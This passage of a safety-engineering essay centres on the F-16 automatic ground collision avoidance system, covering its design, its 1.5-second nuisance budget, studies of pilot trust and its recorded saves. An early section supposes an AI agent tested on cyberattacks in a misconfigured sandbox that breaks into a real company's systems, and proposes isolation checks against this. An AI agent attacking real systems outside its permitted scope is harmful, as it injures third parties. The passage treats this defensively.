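The argument that a system is safe because its capabilities are limited also stops holding as models improve. Each new model would need a fresh assessment, and at some point the assurance case would have to rely on the safeguards alone.

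Testing can itself be dangerous if it depends on a false assumption. For example, a test of how well the agent can attack computer systems is acceptable only in an isolated environment, where a successful attack harms nobody. If someone misconfigures the environment and leaves it connected to the internet, the agent could break into a real company's systems while doing what the testers asked.

In such a test, the developer wants the agent to attack, so p is high by design and safety depends almost entirely on the isolation. If the isolation fails, the remaining protection is that the agent might notice that the systems are real and stop. Such a response is a layer of protection too, which is a reason to keep working on how models behave. Bloomfield and Rushby would advise adding independent layers, such as a separate block on outgoing connections.

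In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) proposes conditions for using AI agents that nobody fully understands. They include stating the assumptions explicitly, making particular people responsible, and keeping the evidence current as the system changes. Dykstra also proposes measuring "invalidation latency", in effect how long people keep relying on a claim after an assumption behind it has failed. That time could be very short for an isolated test environment. Before each run, a program inside the environment could try to reach an outside website and cancel the test if it succeeded. It would have to repeat the attempt during the run, because someone could change the configuration after the test starts.

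## The F-16 ground collision avoidance system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force has used it on F-16s since 2014, so its record includes ordinary flying as well as tests. The pilot is the primary controller, and the system serves as a check on the pilot.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity over the Arizona desert. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed "two recover" three times, and a recorded voice in the cockpit called out "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up", but the student did not respond. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled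 it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Service to America Medals, an awards programme for US government employees, describes what appears to be the same rescue and adds that the pilot was regaining consciousness during the recovery.

Pilots who pass out in this way are incapacitated for an average of 12 seconds and need another 15 to recover, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). The whole dive took less time than that, so a better warning would probably not have helped.

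### How the system works

Niedober, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe the steps that the software repeats during flight:

1. It works out where the aircraft is on a digital map of the terrain.
2. It projects the aircraft's path over the map.
3. It builds a profile of the nearby ground from the map.
4. It compares the path with the profile.
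5. If a collision is imminent, it starts a recovery at the last second, and returns control to the pilot as soon as the danger has passed.

To recover the aircraft, the system rolls it to wings-level and then pulls up at 5g, much as a pilot would. Pilots can switch the system off, and Defence Blog reports that they can also override it.

Its designers worked to three requirements, which Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list in order of priority:

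1. **Do no harm** to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. **Do not impede** the pilot's mission with needless recoveries.
3. **Avoid collision** with the ground.

Putting collision avoidance last makes sense because the system cannot save a pilot who has switched it off. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of ground collision seen in the past. If all flights were equally risky, a system that prevented every collision but that pilots switched off on 5% of flights would save fewer aircraft than one that prevented 98% and was always left on. Pilots had turned off earlier warning systems because of nuisance warnings. An analysis of fighter and attack aircraft in 2005–06 found that the rate of ground collisions had not changed despite the many warning systems in use.

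### The nuisance budget

To satisfy the second requirement, engineers had to find out how early a recovery could start without pilots considering it a nuisance. In 1997 test flights, which Sweden joined after American funding ran out, pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They also rated their anxiety, which helped the engineers tell whether a pilot had pulled up sooner or later than intended.

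The flights showed that pilots would accept a recovery that was both aggressive and timely. An aggressive recovery uses much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre, and a timely one starts no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it would still clear the ground. Engineers call this 1.5-second period the nuisance budget.

Earlier designers had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, but the height needed for a recovery varies with the dive. If an aircraft flies at a constant speed v and pulls n times the force of gravity from a dive at angle θ, it loses

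height = (v²/g) × ln((n − cos θ)/(n − 1))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 m/s (about 450 mph) with a 5g pull, and ignoring the time taken to roll level, this gives:

| Dive angle | Latest height to start recovery | Earliest height within the nuisance budget |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 134 m | 284 m |
| 60° | 480 m | 740 m |

No single height works for both dives. A system that always acted at 500 metres would be just in time for the steep dive but would interrupt the shallow one 3.7 seconds before the last safe moment.

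The 1.5-second limit also rules out relying on warnings. Niedober and colleagues report that even a pilot who is aware of the situation needs at least two seconds to react and begin a proper recovery, so a useful warning would have to come too early to meet the limit. They conclude that nobody can design a nuisance-free warning system, so the aircraft has to take control from the pilot and recover automatically.

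Acting late leaves little room for error. Suppose the computer's estimate of the last safe moment can be wrong by up to e seconds in either direction. To be sure of clearing the ground, it must start the recovery e seconds before its estimate. If the estimate is itself e seconds early, the recovery starts 2e seconds early. This must not exceed 1.5 seconds, so e can be at most 0.75 seconds. At 200 m/s, the aircraft travels 150 metres in that time. Errors in the map, the aircraft's position and the predicted recovery must all fit within that allowance. If they don't, the designers must accept either more nuisance recoveries or more crashes.

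### What test pilots and engineers thought

Before the Air Force introduced the system, Koltai, Ho and colleagues studied 15 test pilots who had flown with it (*Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*). They used an online questionnaire and interviews, and observed test pilots at work and at social events. Lyons and colleagues, from the same research group, also report interviews with 15 test pilots.

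Pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They said it did not act sooner than they would have. They also trusted it because it performed reliably in tests, its manoeuvre was familiar, and they respected the engineers. Some said they were more likely to trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it instead of an engineer or manager.

Rumours were an obstacle to trust. According to one, the system had failed to prevent a crash, but the aircraft involved did not have it. Some pilots also thought they had flown with Auto GCAS when they had used a different system. Others said Auto GCAS would be good for their colleagues but that they didn't need it themselves, an attitude that could lead to disuse. Some decision-makers similarly believed that good pilots don't crash, so the system's supporters promoted it as an improvement in combat ability as well as safety.

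Eleven of the test pilots plotted their trust in the system against what they thought it could do. Most began by trusting it too little and ended just below the line where the two matched. Koltai and colleagues interpret this as healthy scepticism. But the pilots supplied both values, so the graph shows only that their trust nearly matched their own opinion of the system, which could have been wrong.

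Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 engineers and interviewed 12 of them. The survey asked how much automation they would accept on a ten-level scale, and 80% of the engineers chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. Among the test pilots, 65% chose the same level. Niedober and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the engineers understood the pilots' needs, although only 46% of the engineers predicted that pilots would choose level 7.

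These studies may give too favourable a picture, because everyone interviewed had helped to develop or test the system. Mark Skoog, a co-author of all three papers, has worked on Auto GCAS for decades.

### What operational pilots thought

*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* analyses a survey of 142 active-duty F-16 pilots. Pilots who found the system easier to use tended to find it more useful, but the relationship was only moderate. About 12% had experienced an activation, so most judged the system without having seen it take control of their aircraft.

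Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study, reported in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. They visited bases including Aviano in Italy and Kunsan and Osan in South Korea, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*.

Ho and colleagues found that pilots generally liked the system, trusted it appropriately, and trusted it more after hearing that it had saved lives. When something went wrong, pilots tended to blame the hardware, which may have protected their trust in the software. This is reasonable if the hardware was at fault, but the system can prevent a crash only if both work. Pilots also said that activations did not harm their reputations, which surprised the researchers, given the old belief that good pilots don't crash.

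The other surprise concerned the chevrons, two arrowheads at the sides of the head-up display, which projects information into the pilot's view. They move together as a collision approaches and meet when the system is about to act. This warning helps pilots anticipate a recovery or pull up first, and test pilots said this increased their trust. But Ho and colleagues found that the chevrons could also change how pilots flew on operations.

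Some test pilots had already worried that others would use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they could fly. Test pilots also disagreed about whether the chevrons should be on by default. Three of the 15 pilots in Koltai and colleagues' study said having Auto GCAS would change how they flew, and one pilot reported being more comfortable flying lower with it.

If the system prevented 98% of collisions, pilots would have to get into fatal situations 50 times as often to cancel out the benefit. But the 98% figure is based on past accidents in which pilots were not using chevrons to fly lower, so it may not apply to pilots who do. Koltai and colleagues propose a simulator experiment in which only some pilots would see the chevrons, to test whether those pilots fly lower.

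### Aircraft saved and the Navy's decision

In the latest official count, from 2022, the US Air Force credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that 13 pilots were saved in the 12 F-16s.

Nobody can be certain that each of these aircraft would otherwise have crashed, but the count is more believable because the system acts so late. If pilots need two seconds to react and the system acts at most 1.5 seconds before the last safe moment, a pilot who has not already begun to respond is very unlikely to recover in time.

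Earlier accident figures also make the count plausible. The Air Force had 34 F-16 ground collisions, with 24 deaths, between 1992 and 2004, according to DefenceTalk's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012). That is about 2.6 collisions a year, compared with about 1.5 F-16 saves a year from late 2014 to 2022. The comparison is rough because the number of aircraft and their flying hours may have changed. A full assessment would also need the number of aircraft that hit the ground despite having the system.

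The Air Force began adding Auto GCAS to its F-35s in 2019. The US Navy was slower, although its Super Hornet programme manager had received orders to pursue the system when Congress was considering the 2019 defence bill. Defense Daily's *Super Hornet Program Directed To Install Auto Ground Collision System* reports that he said installing it would not be difficult but testing might be expensive, asking "how do you test that you didn't fly into the ground".

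The Navy and Marine Corps first developed a related system for their older F/A-18 Hornets. It warns the pilot and takes control only if the pilot does not respond. *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) describes 64 test flights between 2023 and 2025, 16 of them to check for false warnings and needless recoveries. The tests revealed only minor anomalies. By the 3/r rule, however, even 16 flights without a false warning or needless recovery would rule out only rates above about one in five flights, so rarer problems may appear in service.

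In September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reported that the Navy would begin installing Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, which are electronic warfare aircraft. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) reported that the Navy had acknowledged in earlier budget documents that the system could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over the previous two decades.

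### How far the case generalises

Auto GCAS has an unusually well-defined task. The ground stays still, engineers have maps of it, and avoiding it is a clear goal. The system can therefore wait until almost the last moment to act. A car at motorway speeds, however, has to start braking while an obstacle is still far away, and Ford's sensors could misread objects at long range. Waiting for a clearer reading might leave too little distance to stop.

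The system also avoids the main difficulties of human oversight. A fighter pilot is busy flying and does not have to stay alert for hours in case a machine fails, and the software's monitoring does not lapse over time. Auto GCAS takes control during an emergency and returns it once the aircraft is safe, whereas the motorway car hands control to its driver during the emergency. The system's record is good evidence for having machines guard against human mistakes, but it provides little support for relying on humans to catch a machine's mistakes.

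If a machine were flying the aircraft instead of a pilot, engineers might rank the requirements differently. One reason to rank "do not impede" above "avoid collision" is that annoyed pilots may switch the system off. An autonomous controller does not get annoyed, so engineers could set recoveries to start earlier and accept more interruptions, provided the aircraft could still do its job.

The method behind the nuisance budget applies more widely than the 1.5-second figure. Designers can measure how early people will tolerate an intervention and how long they need to respond to a warning. If people need a warning earlier than they will tolerate it, as the F-16 pilots did, the warning will either annoy them or come too late, and designers should consider an automatic response. An automatic response works for an F-16, which can almost always roll level and climb, but not for a system without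 a safe fallback.
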